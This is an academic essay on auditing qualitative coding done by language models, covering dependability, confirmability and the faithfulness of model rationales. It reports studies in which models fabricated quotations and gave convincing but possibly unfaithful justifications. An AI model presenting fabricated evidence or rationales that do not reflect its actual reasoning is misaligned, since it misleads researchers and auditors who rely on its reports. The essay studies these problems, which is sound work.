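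In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to choose which remarks experts should review. Six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled some of the disputed remarks and explained their choices, and a model rewrote the codebook accordingly. Models using the rewritten codebook matched expert labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for a codebook the experts had revised over six months. This kind of codebook change can be explained from the disputed remarks and the experts' reasons, which are on file.

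Repeated runs of one model are a poorer guide to which texts are difficult. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts on which the humans disagreed and on 11 percent of the rest. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2 percent and 1 percent. A model may therefore label the nurse's words the same way every time only because it rarely changes its label on any text.

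### Finding the source of a change

In demonstrations by Camuffo and colleagues, changing the prompt wording, context or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Nakamura and colleagues found much smaller average effects when they switched six parts of their prompt on and off in all 64 combinations. Explicit classification rules helped most, raising agreement with the humans by about three points. The two findings are compatible because individual answers can flip in both directions while the average over many texts barely changes. For most models, rewording the prompt changed the answer more often on texts the humans had disagreed about.

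To assign a change to its source, an auditor needs a record of everything that could have produced it.

| Possible source | How it can change a code | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws a different answer from the same probabilities | Temperature and other settings, and the output of every run |
| Prompt or codebook | New wording, order or rules alter the probabilities | The full text of each version, with its date and the reason for the change |
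| Model version | A different model answers, sometimes under the same product name | The exact model identifier and the date of access |
| Extraction | The software misreads the model's reply when it fills in the fields | The raw reply beside the final record |
| Source text | Someone corrects a transcript or adds the interviewer's question | The exact text the model received |

The log should include abandoned prompts too. Camuffo and colleagues warn that researchers could try one prompt after another until they get the result they want. An auditor who sees only the last prompt couldn't tell whether this had happened.

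Suppose the nurse's record reads "reporting seems futile" in October and "discouraged by the manager" in November. The log shows that the researcher changed both the prompt and the model version in between. The auditor can run each prompt on each version 20 times and count how often "reporting seems futile" appears. The results might look like this.

| | October model | November model |
|---|---|---|
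| October prompt | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| November prompt | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The new prompt accounts for nearly all of the change. If the researcher noted that the new prompt gives priority to managers' reactions because several nurses had described them as decisive, the auditor can trace the variation to a deliberate decision. The auditor then only has to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

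In one respect, variation is easier to track in a model than in a person. A human coder's growing insight may leave no trace unless the coder writes it down. A fixed model does not tire or gain insight from one interview to the next, so any improvement in understanding has to come from something people change, usually the prompt or the codebook, and the auditor can compare the old and new versions line by line.

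Model versions are harder to handle, because a new version amounts to a new coder. Tamme and colleagues measured average agreement of 0.764 to 0.917 between runs of the same model on its own codebook, but only 0.661 to 0.724 between models. These figures need careful interpretation, because two runs counted as agreeing when both left a passage uncoded, and models left a quarter or more of the passages uncoded. If the provider has withdrawn the October model, the auditor has only the stored answers and cannot fill in the left-hand column of the table above. Researchers who use a model with downloadable weights can avoid this by keeping a copy.

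### The same answer every time

Repeated runs show only what varies between them. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) recommends coding each transcript several times and keeping the most common answer, which reduces random variation. But if a model misreads a particular passage in 70 percent of runs, the majority of 11 independent runs will be wrong about 92 percent of the time, and more runs would make the wrong answer even more stable. Keeping only the most common answer also discards the minority answers that might have prompted someone to reread the passage.

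Models often disagree with people consistently. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), researchers ran four models twice on the same material. Kappa between a model's two runs was between 0.871 and 0.995, higher than the agreement between the human coders, so random variation could not explain most of the differences between models and people. Repeating a run cannot show whether a model's reading is better or worse than the humans', and this also applies to the extra mentions that GPT 5.2 counted in both passes through the data-sharing interviews. Someone has to go back to the passages to judge that, which is a matter of confirmability.

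A stated reason can be just as stable and still be wrong about what produced the code. Even if the nurse's opening words alone produced the code, the model might cite "Nothing came back" on every run. If the model cited the silence in one run and the sigh in the next while the code stayed the same, the auditor would have grounds to doubt its justifications. But consistent justifications would not show that the stated reason is correct, because every rerun contains both the opening words and the quotation, so rerunning cannot separate their effects.

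## Confirmability: whether the data support the interpretation

Confirmability depends on the data, not the analyst, so the test is the same whether a person or a model did the coding. The auditor compares the code "reporting seems futile" with what the nurse said and asks whether a reasonable reader could infer the code from those words.

### Four checks on the product

In a 1982 paper, Guba and Lincoln gave the auditor four checks to make on the product of a study. The examples here come from the invented hospital.

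- The units are sensible. A unit that ended at "Nothing came back" would cut off the manager's sigh.
- The categories are sensible. A category that mixed unanswered reports with forms that take too long would hide two different problems.
- The auditor can document the conclusions in those categories. If the final report claims that most nurses gave up for lack of feedback, the passages under that code have to bear this out.
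- Several sources support the conclusions. Other nurses might describe the same silence, and the reporting system's own log would show whether anyone ever replied.

The founding texts differ on which interpretations these checks cover. In his 1981 article, Guba wanted the auditor to certify that every interpretation has supporting data. The 1982 paper exempts the inquirer's own interpretations from tracing. The auditor would therefore have to ask what supports the "because" that the model added to the nurse's words under the 1981 rule, but could leave it alone under the 1982 rule.

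A workable rule for auditors is to trace the evidence behind each interpretation and then judge whether the step from one to the other is reasonable. Exempting interpretations from the audit would leave little to examine except quotations, while requiring a line of transcript for each one would rule out most interpretive work.

An exemption is also harder to justify when a model did the coding. A researcher who spent months on the ward may know things about the manager that never reached the transcript, but a model that received one passage and a codebook has no such knowledge. Anything in its interpretation that goes beyond the passage came from its training or from a guess.

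An auditor can check a single structured rationale by asking four questions. Is the quotation exact, and can the auditor find it? Does the quotation support the code as the codebook defines it? Did the model leave out contrary evidence? Would another code fit just as well?

### Finding the quotation

The worst published result is now old, dating from September 2024, when Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, had Microsoft Copilot analyse five health datasets that human researchers had already analysed and published. They then searched the data for the quotations used by Copilot and by the human researchers. An average of 57.5 percent of Copilot's quotations per study were fabricated, and 36.0 percent were correct. They also could not find 14.8 percent of the quotations in the human researchers' articles. One of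 those teams had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, so some of the missing quotations may be in the other 39.

Later checks found much less fabrication. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a direct reply to Jowsey and colleagues, describes a model-based analysis of one of the same five datasets, on parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. The analysis produced 273 codes, each with a quotation. The quotations checked against the dataset were genuine, although the model had shortened some with an ellipsis, as researchers often do when writing up results.

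In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) checked the quotations from three systems by hand. The systems analysed a two-hour focus group in which seven people with long-term conditions discussed a proposed health tool. A researcher judged whether each quotation matched the transcript and whether it supported the code.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | QualiGPT |
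|---|---|---|---|
| Segments coded | 34 | 79 | 55 |
| No match | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial match | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Facilitator's words coded | 1 | 8 | 5 |

QualiGPT is a set of prompts for using ChatGPT as a coding tool. Outright failures averaged 1.2 percent across the three systems, or 12.4 percent when partial matches and passages spoken by the facilitators are included. The models had been told not to code the facilitators' speech. Searching the transcript would not catch this last error, because the words are there but were spoken by the wrong person. If the interviewer asked the nurse, "Did you feel it was pointless?", the quotation would be exact but would not be evidence of what the nurse felt.

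Small changes of wording are more common than invention. In *LLMCode*, Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen (2025) told a model to reproduce each text exactly and add only its codes, but it sometimes corrected people's spelling. Their software now moves the codes to the closest match in the original text. Instructions still help. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, the first prompt let the models paraphrase, which made the quotations hard to verify, so the researchers rewrote it to require exact words. Training can help too. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) trained a small model on 582 examples, which raised the share of parents' quotations it copied exactly from 25 to 81 percent.

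The measured rate also depends on how strictly the software compares the texts. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged whether chatbot answers broke professional codes of ethics and had to quote the offending words. An exact search found 62 percent of its 1,343 quotations. Another 288 were present but lacked the formatting symbols of the original, and 133 were shortened or reordered. Only 85, about 6 percent, did not occur in the answer at all. The exact search alone would have put the failure rate at 38 percent.

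If a search for a quotation fails, that is a reason to look further, not proof that the quotation was fabricated. A genuine quotation can also be hard to trace to its source, since a phrase like "Nothing came back" might occur in six interviews. The system in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) deals with this by giving every quotation a permanent identifier linked to the speaker's turn it came from, so a reader can go from a theme to the exact place in the transcript.

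### Whether the quotation is enough

An exact quotation may still not support what the model concluded from it. The clearest measurements of this come from a medical study, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and the relevant sections of four treatment guidelines, and required an exact quotation for every claim. They then checked whether each claim had a quotation, whether the quotation appeared in the guideline, and whether it supported everything in the claim. A model judged support, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70.

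Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 percent. When a claim was not fully supported, the quotation usually covered part of it and the model had added the rest. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation included the aspirin, the dose and the risk, but not the twelfth week.

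Most of these additions had support in the guideline sections that the model had read, but the model had quoted too little to show it. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for the missing evidence, the supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. Asking explicitly for quotations that covered every point improved most models' results but did not fully solve the problem.

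An auditor should therefore reread the text around a short quotation before rejecting the code. The second step is harder with interviews than with guidelines, because a guideline either gives the twelfth week or it doesn't, whereas a code such as "reporting seems futile" is a judgement about what someone meant. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of health services, a human researcher and a model picked the same interview quotations but summarised them differently, and the model often drew too general a meaning from them.

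It therefore makes sense to score the quotation and the code separately. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026), in which a model extracted and labelled information for a literature review, uses a simple scheme. A reviewer accepts an item, relabels it if the quotation is sound but the label is wrong, or rejects it. All the quotations reviewed were correct, as were 95 to 98 percent of the labels. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that the errors were in the labels. Checking the passages this way could also settle whether GPT 5.2 overcounted when it found more mentions than the human coder in the interviews Lu and colleagues analysed.

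### The rule between the quotation and the code

Two people who accept the same quotation can still disagree about the code if they disagree about the warrant. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, a warrant is the rule that makes the evidence, or grounds, count in favour of a claim. The nurse's record contains a claim (the code) and evidence ("Nothing came back") but no warrant. The warrant would be something like "people who mention a lack of response right after saying they stopped are giving their reason for stopping."

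In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues used this structure to compare their own coding with GPT-4o's. In 104 interviews, adults described the lasting effects of taking part in the arts, and the task was to mark the segments that mentioned meaningful relationships built on a shared interest in the arts. Two researchers and the model first coded ten segments, compared their reasons and revised the definition and the prompt until all three agreed, which took three rounds. They then coded 100 new segments separately. The model's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was about 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

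The disagreements are more interesting than the score. In one segment, a woman described performing with other former members of a dance programme at a memorial for its founder. The researchers saw no personal relationship in this, because people can work on a project together without becoming close. The model's rationale was that performing together implied a meaningful bond. In another segment, someone had made hip-hop music with three other people. The researchers inferred a meaningful relationship from the history of collaboration, but the model did not, because the speaker's language was professional and not especially warm.

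The coders agreed on what the speakers had said but disagreed about whether working together is a sign of closeness, so more quotations of the same kind would not have helped. Both sides also seem to have changed their answer between the two segments. This may be justified, since a single performance is weaker evidence of closeness than a history of making music together. But an auditor could ask about the change only because the coders' reasons were on file.

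The researchers called the model overzealous in its coding of the dancers, but in other cases they judged its reasoning to be as good as their own. One speaker described an English teacher who had encouraged the speaker to write and had set up a creative writing programme. The researchers coded this as good mentoring, while the model coded it as a meaningful relationship, and the definition did not specify the boundary between the two. One researcher's view of the dancers came partly from having worked on shared projects that led to no lasting friendships. Someone with different experience might have coded that segment differently.

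The justification field in a structured rationale is the natural place for a warrant, but models often fill it with a paraphrase of the quotation plus the word "because", as in the nurse's record. If the prompt asked for the rule in a separate field, the auditor could compare it with the codebook and with the model's reasoning about other passages.

### Evidence left out

A rationale doesn't show what the model left out, so the auditor has to check the transcript for omissions. Staff did this in *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs*, where Claude coded the interviews. They found no invented data or wrongly coded passages, but when they compared Claude's report with the full transcripts, they found that relevant quotations were missing. The lead researcher thought that other excerpts covered some of the same ground. Copilot's omissions in the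 2024 test were much worse, because it took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of datasets that were sometimes more than 150 pages long.

Omitting a passage matters most when it counts against the code. *RAELM*, the software architecture study, made such passages easier to find by labelling each extract with a stance as well as a code. Of 1,057 extracts that evaluated the proposed method, 45 percent endorsed it, 41 percent criticised it and 14 percent were mixed. A reader who doubts a favourable finding can turn to the critical extracts. The hospital study could do the same by marking each remark about feedback as supporting or contradicting the idea that reports are pointless. Readers could then easily find the remarks of any nurse who got a prompt reply and still stopped reporting.

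Sometimes the contrary evidence is in the passage itself. In one of the Danish interviews that Jeldtoft and Yousef used, the interviewer asks about maternity or parental leave. The speaker answers that "there was no such thing back then", then recalls about three months at home with the children. The model assigned the code "no formal parental leave" and cited the three months as support, on the grounds that the speaker had named no specific policy. An auditor would keep the code, since people can stay at home without a formal right to leave, but would replace the justification, because it left out the plain denial, which was the best evidence, and relied on the remark that most obviously counts against the code.

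### A rationale that looks like an audit

Rival codes are harder to notice than missing quotations, because a record that lists only one code doesn't show that others were possible. *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis* (Baidwan, 2026), a student project at the University of Victoria, looked for this problem in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads. Baidwan chose eight interviews about open teaching practices because many passages could be read in several ways. Over twelve prompts, Baidwan logged 20 analytic decisions, noting what led to each one and what changed as a result.

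The tool gave one reading without mentioning others. It coded one passage as "philosophical motivation", although the words also fitted "institutional critique". When Baidwan asked it to reconsider, it acknowledged alternatives. Given explicit criteria, it began to leave some excerpts uncoded and explain why, but it still did not flag the ambiguous ones.

Baidwan also asked for a map of how well the codes covered the interviews. The result resembled a formal audit report, but it had no stable location markers, so nobody could check its claims against the transcripts. Every confidence rating was an unsupported "High", so the ratings couldn't help an auditor decide which passages to reread. Baidwan concluded that such output "may perform methodological accountability without providing it". The project covered one tool and one sequence of prompts and did not measure how often these problems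 occur, but it is good evidence that a convincing format can hide them.

Justifications can impress expert readers too. In Jeldtoft and Yousef's blind comparison, Mistral 7B and three human researchers coded five interview passages, each containing two questions and two answers. The model was small enough to run on the researchers' own equipment, which kept the interviews private. Two experts rated how well the codes captured each passage's meaning, giving the model an average of 3.40 out of 5 and the humans 3.13, though the humans did better on two passages. The model had a wider lead for the clarity and adequacy of its justifications, with full marks on two passages.

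Changing a few scores could reverse the coverage result. The justification result is more consistent, but it may reflect the writing more than the evidence. A researcher who knows the project may jot down a few words where a model writes a full sentence, and experts rating clarity will prefer the sentence. The same model attributed a happy family to the grandmother, who had not mentioned one. The wording of a rationale may still help predict whether its code is right. Jeldtoft and Yousef attribute auditability to the whole workflow, which stores links between passages, codes and themes, and not to any transparency in the model.

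### The nurse's record

The auditor needs the codebook to answer the four questions about the nurse's record. Suppose that, under its rules, coders use "reporting seems futile" when a speaker connects not reporting with a lack of response, and "discouraged by the manager" when a speaker connects not reporting with a manager's reaction.

| Question | Result for "reporting seems futile" |
|---|---|
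| Is the quotation exact and locatable? | The words are exact, but the record gives no interview number or line. |
| Does it support the code? | Only together with the sentence before it, since "Nothing came back" alone does not mention reporting. |
| Did the model leave out contrary evidence? | It left out the sigh, which is a response of a kind. |
| Would another code fit as well? | "Discouraged by the manager" meets its own definition equally well. |

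The researcher can easily fix the first two problems by adding the location and extending the quotation to "I stopped filing near-miss reports. Nothing came back". The code then fits its definition, provided the auditor accepts that saying two things in a row connects them. The same assumption also allows the rival code, because the sigh comes immediately afterwards.

Rereading the passage about the sigh does not settle which code fits better. If the sigh was a reproach, it points to the manager. But the nurse said the manager would "just" sigh, which could also mean that the manager did nothing else, in which case the sigh is another example of reports leading nowhere. Since both codes remain plausible, the auditor can confirm that the data support "reporting seems futile", but not that they support it better than the alternative or that the "high" confidence is justified. If the codebook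 allows only one code per passage, the researcher needs more evidence, such as the rest of the interview or a conversation with the nurse.

So far the auditor has used only the transcript, the codebook and the record, without needing to know which model generated the record, how it was trained or what happened inside it when it processed the passage. The verdict would have been the same if a student had written the record. An outsider with the transcripts can therefore decide whether the data support a code even if the provider discloses nothing about the model or has withdrawn it.

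## Whether an outsider can retrace an expert's interpretation

The nurse's record was easy to audit because it consisted of one passage, one codebook and one label. After a year on the wards, though, a researcher may report that nurses treat a near miss as a private matter between colleagues, even if no nurse said so. The researcher reached this view gradually, partly from what nurses left out and partly from seeing two of them quietly correct a drug chart together. An auditor will want to know how the researcher got from the interviews to the finding, and the researcher may be unable to explain it.

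In *Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails*, Cutcliffe and McKenna (2004) argued that experts should not have to leave an audit trail for outsiders to retrace their interpretations. They criticized the audit that Halpern designed and Lincoln and Guba adopted, calling its use to confirm findings "an exaggeration of the case for method". In their view, a missing audit trail does not necessarily count against a finding, particularly an expert's finding.

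### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

Cutcliffe and McKenna start their argument from Patricia Benner's work on how nurses become experts. Benner used a model of skill in which beginners follow rules and perform haltingly, while experts no longer notice the rules. An expert nurse who is asked to explain a decision is likely to say that it felt right. Cutcliffe and McKenna think expert analysts work the same way. They go straight to the central theme of a set of interviews and cannot easily explain how they found it.

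Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. If an expert's analysis depends on it, the audit trail will have gaps at the most important points. An auditor who judges by procedure could then rate the expert below a beginner who followed a manual.

One weakness of the comparison with nursing is that a nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse soon finds out whether that was right and can learn from mistakes, while a researcher who misunderstands forty nurses may never find out. Cutcliffe and McKenna also decline to say how much experience makes someone an expert, and admit that their account of expertise is underdeveloped. Exempting experts requires a way to tell them from people who are merely confident, and admired findings can't be the test if they are admired because an expert produced them.

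Experts can also record part of an interpretation that relies on tacit knowledge. In a commentary published with the paper, Tina Koch, another professor of nursing, describes often being tempted to analyse interviews intuitively and agrees that experts can set rules aside. But Koch can still list the steps involved: rereading the transcripts, drawing out the most significant statements, and arranging them into an account that answers the research question. An expert who cannot say why a statement seemed significant can still record which statements they chose. Since people are often wrong about the reasons for their own judgements, that record may be better evidence than an explanation.

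Cutcliffe and McKenna also mention Einstein and the mathematician John Nash as people who may see a conclusion without being able to describe how they reached it. But Einstein published derivations and Nash published proofs, which others could check without knowing how either man had come up with the ideas. A qualitative finding has no proof, but its author can still set out the evidence for it separately from how it came to mind.

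### Two conclusions from the same problem

Lincoln and Guba wanted the auditor to judge whether the researcher's inferences were logical. Cutcliffe and McKenna object that two people can reason logically about the same problem and reach conflicting conclusions. Their example comes from mental health care, where some suicidal patients kill themselves despite close observation.

One response is that nurses observe badly and need better training, and the other is that observation is the wrong kind of care. On this second view, suicidal people need hope, a sense that they have choices, and help in understanding why they want to die, and a nurse who only watches them provides none of this. Both arguments follow a chain of reasoning. An auditor who prefers one has not shown that the other is illogical, and Cutcliffe and McKenna conclude that this undermines the purpose of an audit.

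It would do so if the auditor had to reach the researcher's conclusion independently, but Guba and Lincoln did not require that in their 1982 paper. They conceded that an auditor may lack the researcher's insight, and asked only whether the conclusions follow sensibly from the data. Both arguments about observation could pass that test.

The auditor could still check the facts each argument depends on. The case for training needs evidence that skilled observation prevents deaths. Both arguments also rely on the failure rate of observation. Cutcliffe and McKenna say that up to 25 percent of people under observation still kill themselves, which is implausibly high. The figure in the government reports they cite may instead be the share of suicides among hospital patients that happened under observation. An auditor could settle this by reading the reports, without having a view on how best to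 care for suicidal patients.

The objection is more damaging to Sandelowski's stricter 1986 test, under which a study is auditable if a second researcher could reach comparable conclusions. Sandelowski seems to have become more doubtful about such demands. In *Rigor or rigor mortis* (1993), Sandelowski warned that the search for validity in qualitative work is often rigid and that the search for reliability may threaten validity. Cutcliffe and McKenna cite a later Sandelowski article for the view that an auditor who follows the trail will not necessarily reach the same findings.

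### Findings that go beyond the words

Lincoln and Guba thought an auditor could easily determine whether findings were grounded in the data, provided the researcher had kept the right links between the two. Cutcliffe and McKenna accept this for descriptive findings, which stay close to what participants said. "Reporting seems futile" is a short step from "Nothing came back", but the claim that nurses treat near misses as private is much further from any one transcript. Cutcliffe and McKenna worry that an auditor who cannot trace such a claim will suspect the researcher of forcing a pet theory onto the interviews or inventing the claim. They think the most illuminating qualitative research goes beyond description, so an audit would be least useful for that research.

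This difficulty helps explain how a concern for reliability can harm a study, making it easier to check but less interesting to read. Researchers who expect an outsider to trace every code have a reason to choose codes that stay close to the participants' words. Second coders can have the same effect if they see only isolated passages. They cannot use what the first coder learned from the other interviews, so the two will agree most easily on the obvious codes.

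But a researcher can still give evidence for a finding that is hard to trace. The ward researcher could list the interviews in which nurses told a colleague about an error and nobody else, add the field note about the drug chart, and include any nurses who went straight to a manager. An auditor might never have thought of the theme from this material, but could judge whether the theme fits the material and whether the researcher dealt with the exceptions. If the researcher can't produce such a list, readers have good reason to be wary, however experienced the researcher is.

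### An auditor who was not there

Cutcliffe and McKenna also doubt that an outsider can confirm anything. The researcher gets to know the participants and tries to understand their world as they describe it. The auditor arrives near the end and keeps a distance to avoid being drawn onto the researcher's side. People in such different positions will probably interpret the material differently.

Cutcliffe and McKenna blame the demand for distance on the period when the audit began. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many nursing researchers copied the methods of medical science, and qualitative researchers had to defend themselves against charges of bias. Cutcliffe and McKenna argue that an auditor who looks for bias will always find it, because qualitative researchers deliberately choose their literature, setting and participants, and bring their own creativity to the analysis.

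Guba was answering critics of this kind, but the criticism could still have been fair. An auditor with the files can also tell deliberate choices from distortions. For example, interviewing only nurses who stopped reporting is a choice that suits the question, but leaving out a nurse because that nurse received prompt replies and stopped anyway distorts the result.

Koch replies that Cutcliffe and McKenna attack a narrow, dated version of the audit and ignore later ones, including Koch's own. Koch considers the readers the real auditors. The researcher keeps a journal of decisions, new ideas and moments of discomfort, and works parts of it into the published text. Readers can then follow how one person reached one interpretation at a particular time. They may interpret the material differently and still find the account believable.

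This answers the worry about insight, because nobody has to repeat the researcher's discovery. However, readers see only the parts of the journal that the researcher publishes. Koch's readers could learn why the researcher began to think of near misses as private, but only someone with access to the files could discover that six transcripts contradicted this interpretation.

Another problem with the outside audit is that once the interviews are over, the researcher often can't repair the faults an auditor finds. This is a good argument against auditing every study at the end, but a weaker one against keeping the records, because a researcher can't know in advance which findings people will question. In 1928, Margaret Mead published a famous account of growing up in Samoa. Derek Freeman challenged it in 1983, long after anyone could have repeated the fieldwork. Scholars were still consulting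 Mead's field notes in the 1990s as part of the dispute.

### Judging a theory by its use

Cutcliffe and McKenna propose judging an expert's theory partly by its "fit and grab", terms used in grounded theory, a method of building theories from data. They ask whether the theory explains and predicts events and solves problems for the people it is about. If it does, they think it matters less whether the researcher followed a recognised method.

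Suppose the hospital acts on the theme "reporting seems futile" by answering every report within a week, and the number of reports doubles. That would be valuable evidence that no audit could supply. But the manager may also have stopped sighing because senior staff had begun to read the replies. The increase would then seem to support the futility theory even if the manager had been the main problem. The hospital also has to pay for the change before it sees the result, whereas an audit can find a badly supported theme beforehand.

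Grab is less reliable than fit. A theory may appeal to nurses because it repeats what they already believed about management. Guba's member check also has problems, which Sandelowski used to illustrate the practical, theoretical and even moral problems of all procedures for making qualitative work trustworthy. A nurse may not recognise their own experience in a theme drawn from forty interviews, and if they object, the researcher has no obvious rule for deciding whose reading should prevail.

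Cutcliffe and McKenna are right that a missing audit trail does not refute a finding. But until someone has put the finding to use, an outsider without a trail to check can judge it by little more than the researcher's reputation.

### The open letter against generative AI

The idea that interpretation belongs to a particular person came up again in a dispute about language models. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Its five authors include Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis. The letter calls for "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", one who brings a point of view to the data and keeps examining it.

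*Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), a blog post that welcomes the letter, summarises the letter's three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. The letter presents the last ground as more ethical than methodological, but connected to the other two.

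The letter rules out generative AI at every stage of reflexive analysis, including the first round of coding, but accepts that machines can do word-counting methods such as content analysis. The nurse's record came from a model applying a fixed codebook, which is not reflexive analysis, so the letter's main argument does not clearly apply to it. Some critics think the letter makes a broader claim than its title, because it also says that qualitative research in general should remain a human practice.

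According to the letter, a better audit trail would not make a model's reflexive analysis acceptable. A human researcher's trail includes their own expectations and reflections. Researchers can test for the leanings a model picks up in training, but the letter requires a person who reflects on their point of view while interpreting. Keeping every prompt and output doesn't provide such a person or reduce the harm to workers and the environment.

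Several replies appeared within months. One of them, Stefano De Paoli's *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, borrows from Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they perform. De Paoli asks whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He thinks critics who demand real understanding are making a philosophical claim that no experiment could settle.

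De Paoli also disputes the earlier test in which Copilot invented most of its quotations. In that test, Copilot received a whole dataset and a single prompt asking for every phase of the analysis. For the study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, it produced no themes about the practitioners who work with them. De Paoli had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merged the duplicate codes, and then asked for themes. GPT-4o produced six themes for the practitioners, several of which resembled those in the published study. He matched them mainly by their labels, which is a loose comparison, and he doesn't think GPT-4o did better than the original researchers. The result is good evidence that the Copilot test was a poor guide to what models can do, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o arrived at any particular code.

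De Paoli answers the complaint that models are opaque by pointing out that people fly in aeroplanes without knowing how they work. But passengers can trust aeroplanes partly because engineers inspect them and investigators read the flight recorders after a crash, so the comparison supports keeping records more than it supports doing without them.

Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, cites a study in which a model agreed with expert analysts 96 percent of the time across 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. Goh runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. The figure is also unlikely to persuade Braun and Clarke, who reject agreement between coders as a measure of reflexive work.

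A more relevant disagreement in that study concerned a pupil's personal anecdote, which the model counted as evidence for an argument but the analysts had dismissed. The mismatch led the analysts to rethink what they meant by reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can provoke reflexivity without possessing it. That is a sensible argument against banning the tools, though it still leaves the reflexive work to people, as the letter recommends.

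Other replies also keep the researcher in charge. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend generative AI as analytic support under close human control. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify rejecting all uses of generative AI. Greenhalgh would rather ask who has the authority to decide what the data mean, and distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people.

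An audit trail can help readers tell whether the researcher or the model led an analysis. Suppose a methods section says that a researcher reviewed all of a model's codes. If the log shows that the researcher accepted 1,000 codes in twenty minutes, the model led the analysis. The claim of human control is much more believable if the log records that the researcher reopened transcripts, rejected codes and rewrote definitions.

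### Whether an accurate model earns the same exemption

Much of what happens in an expert's mind leaves no record, which makes the expert's steps hard to state. A model's steps are also hard to state, even though anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can record every number it computes while processing the nurse's words. The record is a list of billions of numbers, which a reader can't follow as a reason for choosing "reporting seems futile". If experts may skip the audit because they cannot spell out their steps, someone could argue that an accurate model should be allowed to skip it too.

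Cutcliffe and McKenna exempted experts because of their long experience and close engagement with the participants. Being unable to explain a judgement was not enough, since a careless beginner may be just as unable to explain one. Their argument also seems to depend on an assumption they do not discuss, that an expert can be called to answer for a finding.

Experience carries over best to models. A model has learned from far more text than any researcher could read, and researchers can measure how accurately it applies a given code. That measurement may be better evidence than a professor's reputation, because anyone can repeat the test. But the result applies only to the codes, texts and model version tested. High overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on some texts, such as those on which Nakamura and colleagues' human coders disagreed. The nurse's words are probably such a text,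 so a high average is weak evidence that the model chose the better code for them.

One of the main reasons to doubt an outsider's judgement is that only the researcher has engaged with the participants. This reason does not apply when a model receives only a transcript. An auditor can read the same passage and codebook, and the model has had no contact with the nurse that would give the auditor reason to defer to it.

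Answerability is also weaker for a model's interpretation. A colleague can ask the ward researcher about the six transcripts that seem to contradict the finding, and the researcher may have to defend the finding in public or withdraw it. A user can ask a model the same question, but the reply is a new output that may depend on how the question was phrased. NotebookLM's output, for example, allowed for other readings only after Baidwan asked it to reconsider. Only the researcher who decided to use the code can answer for it, and doing so requires records.

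Exempting models is therefore hard to justify. If interpretation depends on a personal relationship with participants, there is some case for exempting the expert but none for exempting the model, and the open letter's argument for keeping models out of reflexive work becomes stronger. If only the quality of the result matters, as De Paoli suggests, the model and the expert can be judged on equal terms, but both then need tests and checkable evidence.

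An expert who says "it felt right" at least warns the auditor that the reasons are missing, but a model asked for a structured rationale will usually fill in the justification field whether or not what it writes there had anything to do with its choice of code, so the auditor may get no such warning.

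## Faithfulness: whether the stated reason produced the interpretation

The justification in the nurse's record, that the nurse gave up reporting because earlier reports had brought no response, is easy to believe. But a reader who believes it still does not know whether the missing response had anything to do with the model's choice of code. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's decision.

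Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the model reached its prediction, the judge will rely on reasoning that never took place. They think this combination may be the worst case.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. So the experts in Jeldtoft and Yousef's study who preferred a model's justifications to those of human coders were rating plausibility. Comparing the model's answers with correct ones doesn't measure faithfulness either, because a model can choose the wrong code and accurately describe why it chose it.

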